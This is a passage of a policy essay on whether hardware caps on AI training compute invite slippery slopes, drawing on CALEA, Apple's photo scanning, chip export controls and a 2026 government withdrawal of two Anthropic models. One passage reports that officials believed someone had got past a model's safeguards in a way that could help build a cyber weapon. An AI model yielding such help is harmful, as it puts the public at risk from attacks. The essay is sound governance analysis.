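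The chip controls are the critics' best evidence, because the first rule led to stricter ones, and the 2023 changes were made partly to close loopholes, as Volokh describes. But two of the four changes that tightened the controls lasted only months. The changes also drew wide attention, since each affected large companies that had strong reasons to publicise them.

### Thresholds in AI law

The thresholds in AI law have hardly moved. The European Union's is still 10^25 FLOP, although the Commission can change it without new legislation unless the Parliament or member states object. For a separate threshold, which indicates whether a model is general-purpose, the Commission first suggested 10^22 FLOP and then set 10^23 in guidelines published in 2025. The 10^26 threshold in Biden's order ended when the order was revoked, but California's law on frontier AI, signed in September 2025, and New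 York's RAISE Act, signed that December, use the same number.

Legislators seem to have copied the 10^26 threshold because it was already familiar, which suggests that a number can stay the same once people have settled on it. The duties attached to it changed more. Biden's order mainly required reports to the government, while California also requires the largest developers to publish safety plans. A critic who watches only the threshold could miss that the rules have become stricter.

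A fixed threshold can also come to apply to more people without anyone changing it. When European negotiators agreed on 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, probably only one or two models exceeded it. By mid-2025 the research organisation Epoch AI had counted more than 30. A hardware cap would similarly begin to restrict ordinary companies as computing became cheaper. This requires no later step, so it isn't a slippery slope by Volokh's definition, but it matters to a legislator who accepted the cap because it would affect almost nobody.

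In these cases, numerical caps showed no general tendency to become stricter. But none of the cases closely matches a cap on training compute. The export limits applied to foreign buyers, and the AI laws impose duties without forbidding any amount of training. The limits of the 1990s rose largely because they had become impractical, whereas a cap built into chips might remain enforceable for longer. Better algorithms would also give officials a reason to lower the cap. The strongest protection against tightening is probably that a precise number is easy to compare with the original one.

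### Would anyone notice a firmware update?

Suppose chips install new firmware every three months, and each update lowers the cap by 10 per cent. No single cut looks important, but after 22 updates, or five and a half years, the cap is less than a tenth of what it was. To make the same changes by law, a legislature would have to debate and vote 22 times, or vote once on a tenfold cut that would certainly attract attention.

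Most voters would not follow the updates, but the companies planning the largest runs would, because a 10 per cent cut could spoil a project worth hundreds of millions of dollars. In April 2025 the US government restricted Nvidia's H20 chip by letter, without publishing a rule. Within a week Nvidia had told investors to expect charges of up to $5.5 billion, and newspapers around the world had reported it. A government could not quietly lower a cap that already constrained companies of that size.

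Changes that affect smaller or less organised users are easier to miss, and so are changes in what the chips count. Developers often use one model to generate training data for another. Suppose a developer uses half as many operations to generate data as to train, and the cap at first covers only training. If an update makes the chips count both, the most the developer can use for training falls by a third, from 10^26 to about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP, while the published cap stays at 10^26.

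Counting both may be justified, since a developer could otherwise shift work out of the total. But the change would look like a technical correction, and it might arrive in the same update as a dozen security fixes that engineers are reluctant to describe in detail for fear of helping attackers. The approvers who sign the update would need to know how it changes the largest permitted run. If the law fixes only the number and leaves the counting rules to the firmware, a legislator who checks that the number is still 10^26 will not learn that the limit has become stricter.

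## When one control becomes a precedent for another

An official who wants a new control can often point to an old one and ask why the law should treat the two differently. For example, if telephone companies must let police listen to calls, it looks odd to exempt a company that carries calls over the internet. This argument can succeed even if the old control saved no money and changed nobody's view of what is reasonable.

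Someone who warns that a compute cap would set a precedent may mean any of three things. Judges may extend a ruling to cases that seem similar (judicial precedent). A legislature or agency may cite an existing duty to justify a similar one (regulatory precedent). Or one government may demand from a company what another government already gets (international precedent).

Courts can extend a precedent in small steps because legal tests are vague at the edges, so most observers will accept any of a range of decisions. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judicial-Judicial Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes and the Extension of Precedent* describes a judge who finds that courts have imposed liability in four fairly similar cases, A, B, C and D. The judge may quickly conclude that liability is the rule for everything between A and D. If the fourth case were very different from the others, a busy judge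 would be more likely to examine it closely. Courts can therefore extend a rule from A to D even if no court would have done so in one step.

An agency needs wording in a statute that supports extending a control, but a foreign government may need only a market that a company wants to keep. In August 2010 the United Arab Emirates announced that it would suspend BlackBerry's email and messaging services, which its security agencies could not monitor. Its ambassador in Washington said it wanted only the compliance that BlackBerry's maker already gave the United States and other governments. The Emirates dropped the plan that October, saying that BlackBerry now met its rules, but didn't publish the terms.

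### "We cannot do that"

Courts are reluctant to order a company to do something it has no means of doing, so a company that already has the means has a weaker defence. BT found this when film studios sought a court order making it use its child-abuse filter to block a pirate site.

American wiretap law developed partly through such disputes. The House Judiciary Committee's *Telecommunications Carrier Assistance to the Government* (1994) describes a telephone company that refused to help the FBI with an authorised wiretap. A federal appeals court held in 1970 that the law did not require the company to help, and two months later Congress added a duty to assist, "with little debate". In 1977 the Supreme Court upheld an order that made New York Telephone help install devices for recording dialled numbers, partly because the company regularly used such devices itself to check bills and detect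 fraud.

Those disputes were about helping with existing equipment. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order for Apple to write new software that would help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple objected to having to create a tool that did not exist. The government dropped the case after finding another way into the phone, so no appeal court ruled on the objection.

A chipmaker can truthfully tell a court that it cannot disable a customer's chips if they have no off-switch, but not if it holds the key that signs their operating licences. If several states must sign each licence, the chipmaker can truthfully say that it can't act alone, but only as long as the approval rules stay the same.

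### CALEA

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) required telephone companies to build their networks so that the police could carry out authorised wiretaps, which made being unable to comply a breach of the law. The FBI had given Congress a list of 183 cases in which new technology hindered surveillance. In 54 of them, a mobile network couldn't handle enough taps at once. Congress authorised $500 million to adapt existing equipment.

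The bill's supporters promised it would stay narrow. The FBI's director testified that the police would get no more and no less access than before, and the House Judiciary Committee wrote that it intended the requirements to be "both a floor and a ceiling". The police could not dictate a network's design, and only a company's own employees could activate a tap at its switching centre. A company would have to decrypt a customer's messages only if it had supplied the encryption and could still undo it. The committee said the bill was not "in any way a precursor" to limits on encryption. It also said the bill did not cover internet service providers. Earlier drafts had covered every provider of electronic communications, which the committee considered neither practical nor justified.

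Some of these promises were firmer than others. The statute exempted "information services", but only the committee's report gave internet providers as an example. The statute also let the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) extend the duty to any service that was "a replacement for a substantial portion of the local telephone exchange service", if doing so was in the public interest.

In March 2004 the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the FCC to apply CALEA to the internet. The FCC's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services* (2005) extended CALEA to broadband and to internet calls that connect with the ordinary phone network, and gave companies 18 months to comply. The FCC relied on the law's replacement clause, which it had never used before.

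The FCC had to read the clause broadly. The committee's report had described a service that replaced the local telephone for a substantial portion of the public in a state, which sounds like a test of how many people use the service. The FCC decided that the service only had to replace a substantial function of one subscriber's phone line. Broadband qualified because people had previously used their phone lines to dial up the internet.

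The FCC also had to deal with CALEA's exemption for information services. In 2002 it had ruled that cable broadband was purely an information service under another act, which defined the term almost identically. It now decided that a service could be partly exempt under CALEA. Companies had to make data transmission open to wiretaps, but not email storage or web hosting.

Two commissioners who voted for the order admitted doubts about its legal basis. Michael Copps called the statute "undeniably stretched" and Kathleen Abernathy wrote that the approach was "not without legal risk", according to InternetNews' *FCC CALEA Order Challenges Continue*. *Statement of Chairman Kevin J. Martin* (2005) calls the order "an important first step". The further steps it lists are rules on costs, standards and enforcement, so a critic could easily make too much of that phrase.

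Universities and others challenged the order and lost 2–1 in the D.C. Circuit's *American Council on Education v. Federal Communications Commission* (2006). Under the *Chevron* doctrine of the time, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even if they thought another reading was better. Judge Harry Edwards, dissenting, wrote that the FCC was trying to "squeeze authority from a statute that does not give it". He accepted that the replacement clause could cover internet calls and objected only to including broadband. Senator Patrick Leahy, CALEA's main sponsor, sided with the dissent. CBS News' *White House Wins Wiretap Appeal* (2006) reports his complaint that the ruling took a statute meant for "the telephone system of 1994" and applied it to the internet twelve years later.

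The universities had also argued that the FCC might later extend the duty throughout their private networks. The D.C. Circuit refused to consider this, because a fear about what an agency may do next is not a dispute that a court can decide. The universities could return to court if the FCC did extend the duty. American opponents of a control therefore usually have to make their slippery slope argument to the legislature, before the first step is taken.

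The Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference in 2024, so judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. Edwards's view might have a better chance in court today. But Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion, as it did in CALEA's replacement clause.

Extending CALEA to internet calls arguably served the law's original purpose in 1994, which was to preserve the access police already had, because people were giving up ordinary telephones. Extending it to broadband is a better example of a slippery slope. Without CALEA, the police would have had to ask Congress for a new law, and Congress had deliberately excluded internet providers from CALEA. Congress might well have agreed after the attacks of September 2001. But because CALEA already existed, the agencies could ask the FCC to reinterpret it instead, and they did.

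### Apple's photo scanning

On 5 August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to its iCloud storage service. As Verdict describes the plan, software would turn each photo into a hash, a short code derived from the image, and compare it with hashes in a database from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. If an account had enough matches, Apple's staff would review them before the company closed the account and alerted the authorities.

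Such software compares codes without interpreting the picture, so it would work equally well on a banned cartoon or a photo of a protest. A new use would need only new entries in the database. ACLU (2021), an open letter to Apple from civil rights and digital rights groups around the world, warned two weeks later that the tools would be used "to censor protected speech".

Apple answered that it would refuse any government's demand to add other kinds of image, and that it would use only codes supplied by child-safety organisations in at least two countries. But a company that promises to refuse can no longer argue that it is unable to comply. Apple would also have had to refuse many governments. If each of 100 governments independently had a 1 per cent chance of forcing Apple to give way, there would be about a 63 per cent chance that at least one would succeed.

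Apple dropped the plan in December 2022 (IAPP, *Apple details CSAM scanning halt*, 2023). The following August, a campaign group called the Heat Initiative told Apple that it was about to press publicly for action. In a letter to the group's chief executive, Apple (2023) made the same argument as the plan's critics. It wrote that scanning for one type of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance" (quoted in AppleInsider, *Apple provides detailed reasoning behind abandoning iPhone CSAM detection*) and could lead to "a slippery slope of unintended consequences". Pixel Envy's *Apple Issues Statement Ahead of Heat Initiative Launch* (2023) contrasts the letter with Apple's earlier assurance that it would refuse demands to scan for other content.

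Apple's reversal is only modest evidence of a slippery slope. The company had other reasons to give up the plan, including the risk that data thieves would exploit the system and probably the bad publicity. Because Apple never launched the scanning, nobody found out what governments would have asked for. Still, Apple deals with many governments and knows better than most outsiders what they request. No law required the scanning, so the case doesn't show a law being broadened. The plan didn't need new hardware either, because Apple could have added the software to phones people already owned.

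### China and the H20

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip, meaning hidden ways for an outsider to access or control it. About two weeks earlier, Nvidia had said the US government would let it resume selling the chip in China. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips, and claims by unnamed American experts that the technology to track Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 had either capability. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

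The regulator cited China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. These laws are broad enough to let it question a supplier, so the summons barely extended their use. The summons also did not depend on any control hardware, since a bill in Congress and some experts' claims were enough to prompt it.

China objected to a power it thought the United States might have over chips in Chinese data centres, rather than demanding a power another government already had. In the following weeks, Chinese officials also discouraged companies from buying the H20. They wanted to promote Chinese chips anyway, so the security complaint may have been partly a pretext. Even so, the episode suggests that other states may reject control hardware when they suspect a rival can control it.

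### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government now reviews the most capable AI models before release, but it has not published the rules. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered or who had access to it.

The framework was voluntary at first. An executive order of 2 June 2026 stated that nothing in the relevant section authorised "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users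 by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

Officials believed that someone had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could help produce a cyber weapon. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the method had exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

The Commerce Department restricted access to an AI model with an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a licence to export something. Rozenshtein thinks this was the first time the government had used export controls to do so. The department had already sent such letters to Nvidia about chips bound for China, as HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes.

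Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains how far Commerce had to stretch the law. One regulation Commerce cited deals with military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, but the letter covered foreigners from every country. Commerce also treated access inside the United States as an export. Under the export rules, releasing technology to a foreigner on American soil can count as exporting it to that person's country. But people who use Fable receive answers without seeing the model's weights or code. Commerce had said in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and it had long treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

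The best argument for Commerce's reading is that a rival can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay counters that engineers can also, with difficulty, recover a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the rules don't treat sharing that version as an export of this kind. Rozenshtein, who is more sympathetic to the government, thinks the legal framework is at least plausible because some of a model's answers, such as help with a cyberattack, might themselves count as controlled technology. But in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring foreign remote access under export law, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

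The order didn't last long. On 26 June Commerce let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain*. Commerce lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, a week after a company challenged the order in court.

By then the order may already have influenced another company. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and it reportedly received approval for a broad launch in July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic, and that the steps together amounted to licensing. The government had just shown what it could do to a company that refused, so its request was harder to turn down than it would have been a month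 earlier, though OpenAI might have agreed to a cautious launch anyway.

Earlier chip controls probably contributed a little, because they had made officials familiar with the letters. But the legal power behind the letters was more general, and the government was already in dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had tried to designate a supply-chain risk.

Anthropic ran the models on servers and could cut off access itself, so the government needed no control hardware in the chips. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls "can only function where physical chokepoints exist". That is true of a model whose weights anyone can download, but not of one whose weights a law-abiding company keeps private.

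Defenders of a compute cap can point out that a government without one still stopped a company, so voting against a cap offers less protection than critics suppose. Critics can reply that this government singled out one company and reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. An authority that issued operating licences could single out a company with less legal difficulty.

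The executive order's licensing clause was also narrow. It meant only that this section of the order did not authorise licensing, which left officials free to look for authority elsewhere. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) nonetheless describes the order as having "explicitly barred" mandatory licensing. A legislator who wants a compute cap to stay narrow would need a clause that forbids officials to use the hardware for other purposes under *any* law.

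### What a compute cap would invite others to do

A cap of 10^26 FLOP gives judges little to extend by analogy, since a training run either exceeds it or doesn't. Courts would have more influence if a company held the signing keys, because a judge could order the company to use them in a dispute unrelated to AI safety, for example to stop a bankrupt customer's chips.

Regulatory precedent is the larger domestic danger. A cap would establish that the government may require chips to block certain work, and an agency could cite it when proposing that chips also be blocked from running outside approved countries. Officials may also need the power to extend the cap to new kinds of chip, because developers would otherwise escape it by switching to hardware that the law doesn't mention. That power would resemble CALEA's replacement clause. Congress could limit it by writing the exemptions into the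 statute instead of a committee report, and by requiring a vote before an agency covers a new class of chips, but the law would then adapt more slowly to new hardware.

A slippery slope argument is harder to make about international precedent, because supporters of the cap want other states to copy it. Rivals can't limit training together if only one of them has the hardware. If China put the same 10^26 limit into its chips and let others verify it, an American legislator who favoured the cap would count that as a success, not as a harmful later step.

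She would probably feel differently if another government copied the power to refuse licences and used it to shut down a critic's computers. Whether a cap encourages such copying depends on its design and on who controls it. If Washington alone renewed licences for chips in the Gulf, a Gulf government could ask for the same power over chips on its own territory, as the Emirates did with BlackBerry. It could also refuse to buy the chips. If an operation counter's rules needed the consent of several states, a government that joined would get a say over the common threshold but couldn't shut down chips by itself. Verification-only hardware would encourage governments to demand records, though a signed statement that a run stayed under the limit would reveal less than full logs.

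Imitation is therefore more likely to be the intended result if states share control of the cap from the start, and more likely to lead down a slippery slope if one state imposes the cap on chips that others have bought. Petrie and colleagues sketch a path that reaches a shared agreement only at the end, so the first system that other governments saw would probably be controlled by one country.

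## When a limit on computing needs constant tightening

When people openly ignore a law, even some who opposed it may want the government to enforce it harshly. Volokh calls this an "enforcement need" slippery slope. Because the first control works badly, people who would have preferred no law at all provide the extra votes for a stricter one.

### Voters who dislike a ban but dislike lawbreaking more

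In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Enforcement Need Slippery Slopes*, Volokh imagines that marijuana is legal and that any change in the law needs 55 per cent of the vote. The government could leave it legal, ban it and enforce the ban lightly, or ban it and enforce the ban with intrusive searches and strict penalties. Voters rank these options in six ways:

| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
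|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Legal | Lenient ban | Strict ban |
| 20% | Legal | Strict ban | Lenient ban |
| 20% | Lenient ban | Legal | Strict ban |
| 10% | Lenient ban | Strict ban | Legal |
| 10% | Strict ban | Legal | Lenient ban |
| 30% | Strict ban | Lenient ban | Legal |

The votes then go as follows:

- A strict ban from the start gets 50 per cent and fails.
- A lenient ban gets 60 per cent and passes.
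- Strict enforcement, proposed once the lenient ban is in force, gets 60 per cent and passes.
- A return to legal marijuana then gets 50 per cent and fails.

The swing voters are the 20 per cent who most want marijuana legal but prefer a strictly enforced ban to a lenient one. They think a ban is slightly unwise, but that a law people break with impunity is worse. They oppose any ban while marijuana is legal, then vote for strict enforcement once a ban exists. Strict enforcement gains these voters and loses the 10 per cent who like a lenient ban most and legal marijuana least, so its support rises from 50 to 60 per cent.

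The losers are the 20 per cent who wanted a lenient ban and nothing harsher. Without their votes, the lenient ban would have got 40 per cent and failed. The swing voters couldn't get their first choice, legal marijuana, by proposing to repeal the lenient ban, because only 40 per cent of voters prefer legal marijuana to the lenient ban.

Volokh's real example is William Howard Taft, who opposed Prohibition before it was enacted because he thought it would be difficult or impossible to enforce, but later upheld harsh enforcement, including warrantless wiretaps. Volokh suggests several reasons why such attitudes may be common. A ban drives out the most law-abiding sellers, so voters come to picture a less sympathetic lawbreaker. Politicians who back down look weak, and it is easier to say that a good policy needs more enforcement than to admit that the policy was a mistake.

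A compute cap would become less effective over time even if every company obeyed it. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, so a cap of 10^26 FLOP permits more capable models each year. A company that trains a better model under the cap has broken no rule, and voters have little reason to be angry with it. Some people will try to evade any cap, and officials will then ask for more enforcement. But most of the pressure to tighten a cap would probably come from officials and campaigners who see that it no longer serves its purpose.

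Such pressure doesn't always win. When faster machines overtook the American limits on computer exports in the 1990s, the government mostly raised the limits.

### The arithmetic of a falling cap

Suppose that each year developers need g times fewer operations to train a model of a given capability. If the cap starts at C0 operations, holding capability constant requires

cap after t years = C0 / g^t

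With g at 3 and a starting cap of 10^26 FLOP, the cap must fall to about 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.2 × 10^24 after four. In a real training run, an H100 might manage about 40 per cent of its full speed, or 4 × 10^14 operations a second, which comes to about 3.1 × 10^21 over 90 days. The original cap therefore allows a 90-day run on about 32,000 chips, and the cap four years later allows one on about 400. At $30,000 a chip, the cost of the hardware needed to reach the cap falls from nearly $1 billion to $12 million.

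If chips installed new firmware every three months, each update would have to cut the cap by about 24 per cent. An operation counter could easily follow this schedule, but fixed pods could not, because they take about four years to replace and the required cap would fall 81-fold in that time.

The figure of 3 comes from a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses it in a draft treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work on AI that is much smarter than people. Scher and colleagues warn that progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, which is about two years' progress at the usual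 rate.

### How fast are algorithms improving now?

A lower figure comes from *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026). Patel and Han trained small models with the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, and tested them mainly on multiple-choice questions. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. But the largest of these runs used 10^19 FLOP, a ten-millionth of a 10^26 cap, and the experiment left out any discoveries that companies kept secret.

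More recent evidence suggests faster progress. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

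These numbers can't go straight into the formula, because loss falls both when developers use more computing and when they use it more efficiently. But we can use them to see how much the answer might change. Suppose the two effects together used to equal a 1.5-fold increase in computing each year, and that loss falls by a fixed amount each time this combined total doubles. If loss now falls seven times faster, the combined total must be growing by a factor of 1.5^7, or about 17, each year. If training runs also grew fourfold a year, efficiency accounts for the rest, so g is about 4.25. If the runs didn't grow, g is about 17.

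| Yearly improvement, g | Cap after four years | Chips for a 90-day run at that cap | Years until 16 chips reach the cap in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9, from Patel and Han's small models | 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 2,500 | 12 |
| 3, from Ho and colleagues | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 400 | 7 |
| 4.25, an illustration using Cotra and Denain's rates, with growing runs | 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 100 | 5 |
| 17, the same illustration without growing runs | 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP | Less than 1 | Under 3 |

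The bottom row is hard to believe as a four-year forecast. The forum writer gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems, applied two years of accumulated research and ran several larger training runs in quick succession. If so, much of the acceleration was catching up, and g would fall again. The data also have weaknesses, because the test used OpenAI's own code and OpenAI admits the sample was small, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

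Still, MIRI also thinks recent progress has been much faster than threefold a year (*Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*). A legislator who accepts a cap that falls with g can't tell whether the limit in four years will be 2,500 chips or 100, and that difference greatly affects the later step she has to weigh.

The cap may change g. Companies that can't train larger models have more reason to look for efficient methods, and can use their idle chips to test them. But researchers can confirm that some ideas work only by trying them in very large runs, which the cap would forbid.

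### More chips and more kinds of work

As a cap falls, officials have to watch smaller groups of chips. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 are probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 chips, and think fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. At g = 3, the cap in the example therefore falls in four years from the size of data centre that intelligence agencies can probably find to a size they may miss.

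Their draft treaty would require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Very few individuals own that much hardware. They accept that the limit might have to drop to eight H100s. If algorithms kept improving, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

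The limit would also face pressure to cover more kinds of work. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to teach a model to solve problems, which can improve the model a great deal without changing its pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

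A cap that counted only pretraining would therefore push developers towards reinforcement learning. Scher and colleagues count both, along with fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) and several other methods. They also set a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many of them were free to download. A government can't stop people from running the downloadable models, but it might stop them from making large modifications.

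Inference, or running a finished model, is harder to exempt from controls than it used to be. A model can give better answers by using more computing on each one, and a model that can do AI research can help find better algorithms, which raises g. Scher and colleagues wanted to stop before such models existed, because otherwise controls would have to cover inference too and become more invasive. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to make this necessary. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that by December 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was proposing a legal "speed limit" on AI that builds the next AI.

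Inference is also what most customers pay for. If an operation counter that stops large training runs also limited inference, it could affect everybody who uses the models, not just the few developers who train them. It would have to distinguish a company running research agents from a company answering customers' questions.

### Controlling research to keep the cap still

A government would not have to lower the cap if it could stop algorithms from improving. When g is 1, the formula gives the same cap every year. Scher and colleagues propose this, though they call the need for it unfortunate. Their treaty would restrict the design of better AI chips and research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Countries could not fund, publish or teach prohibited research. Anyone training a model with more than 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved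 list, and inspectors would check the code.

They expect this to affect few people, since perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands have the necessary skills, and they exempt work on particular applications such as medical diagnosis. They cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when private researchers produced it.

To a critic of caps, a later ban on research is much more serious than a later cut to the cap, because it limits what people may investigate and tell one another, not just what companies do with expensive machines. Some of the strongest supporters of a cap think it can't work for long without controls on research, which matters to anyone who supports a cap because it seems narrow.

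Those controls might also be incomplete. If Patel and Han are right that most of the gains come from data, a ban on only model designs and training methods would still leave g at about 1.5. Scher and colleagues include data among the methods they would restrict, but MIRI expects the treaty to limit improvements in data quality only "to some extent".

### Who proposes a cap that can fall

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning the development of AI systems using more than an agreed amount of computing. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a related draft by Miotti and Wasil, under which countries would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. It notes that other treaty proposals would also revise their thresholds as algorithms improve.

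The MIRI draft would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP from the start. That limit is slightly below the level a 10^26 cap would reach after four years at g = 3. At the chip speed used above, a 90-day run would reach it with about 320 chips. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the treaty would have banned it. MIRI chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computing a dangerous model needs, and because algorithms would improve in the year or two before a treaty took effect. MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty (May 2026) gives the same thresholds.

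The draft makes the thresholds easy to change, though it contains no schedule of cuts. The head of the treaty's technical body could change them immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. This emergency power is far more likely to be used to lower a threshold than to raise one, since it is hard to think of a case where forbidding larger training runs would be an urgent danger. The veto protects the two governments, but not a university or a smaller country that both are willing to restrict.

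Scher and colleagues place their treaty among proposals to prevent superintelligence until the world is ready for it, and cite Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) as another.

### Objections to measuring by computing

MIRI concedes that training compute tracks capability only roughly, that the effects of computing used after pretraining are uncertain, and that how to count compute is still ambiguous. It cites the computer scientist Sara Hooker on all three points. MIRI would prefer to limit capability directly, but developers can test a model's capabilities only after training it, which may be too late. They can, however, estimate the number of operations before training.

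Some people conclude that limits should use a measure other than compute. Mowshowitz reports that one of them, who works at METR and writes as Tenobrus, called pretraining loss "directionally much better than just compute" because so much recent progress had come from efficiency. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could better understand and monitor its models.

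A fixed limit on loss works like a compute cap that falls automatically. If a new method cuts the operations needed to reach that loss to a third, developers hit the limit after a third as many operations, and officials don't have to change the limit or estimate g.

But loss leaves out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply for Anthropic. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warned that limiting pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, and that they could use the wait to find better ways to train. Losses are also hard to compare across companies, because they depend on the data and on how each model divides text into pieces. A chip that only counts operations couldn't enforce a limit on loss.

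### Letting the cap go out of date

A legislature could also set a cap and never change it. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10^28 FLOP to train with today's methods. Developers could train it under a fixed cap of 10^26 FLOP after a little over four years if g = 3, or after about seven if g = 1.9. The cap would then no longer prevent the danger it was meant to, but would still inconvenience anyone who wanted to train a larger model.

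But a fixed cap would slow progress in the meantime. Suppose that without a cap, the largest runs would grow fourfold a year while algorithms improved threefold, which together would equal a 12-fold increase in computing each year. A cap at the size of today's largest run would leave only the threefold improvement. After four years, developers would have reached a level they would otherwise have reached in about 21 months, so the cap would have delayed them by more than two years without being tightened. This assumes that the cap doesn't speed up the search for better algorithms and that developers can't make up the difference with computing that the cap doesn't count.

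People who want a cap to buy time need to say how they would use that time. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose letting companies use no more than 15 per cent of their computing to make AI more capable. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent disaster, and want governments to use it to set up a more durable system, such as MIRI's proposed treaty. So people may propose a temporary control intending it to lead to a stricter one.

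### Controlling something else

A limit on the share of computing that goes into research also needs adjusting. One option in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) would make companies spend, for example, at least 70 per cent of their computing on serving customers and at least 25 per cent on safety work that they publish. The government would change these minimums as it measured how capable AI had become. If algorithms improved quickly, it would presumably have to raise them.

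A limit on shares also needs wide coverage from the beginning, whereas a compute cap with a high threshold can ignore small clusters for a few years. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that auditors must account for nearly all of a company's computing, because the company could otherwise do forbidden work on the unmonitored part.

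Lifland and colleagues also suggest letting companies use a model for AI research only once nine months have passed since they finished training it. This rule doesn't go out of date as algorithms improve, because the delay applies equally to every new model. It would slow the use of AI to improve AI, but wouldn't stop a company from training a dangerous model by other means.

Lifland and colleagues' ideal option is to set a maximum level of risk, such as a 1 per cent chance per month of an existential catastrophe, and have independent assessors judge whether a company exceeds it. This limit would never need tightening. But the assessors would have a great deal of discretion, which Lifland and colleagues admit makes the option less robust against malicious or incompetent governments. A legislator who chose it to avoid repeatedly lowering a cap on computing would be accepting more of the discretion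 that makes an operating licence easy to misuse.

### Is planned tightening a slippery slope?

By Volokh's definition, a slippery slope needs a later decision. If a law sets a cap of 10^26 FLOP and schedules it to fall by two-thirds every year, the later cuts need no new decision. A legislator who votes for the law votes for the whole schedule, and she can weigh it as she would any other drawback of the law.

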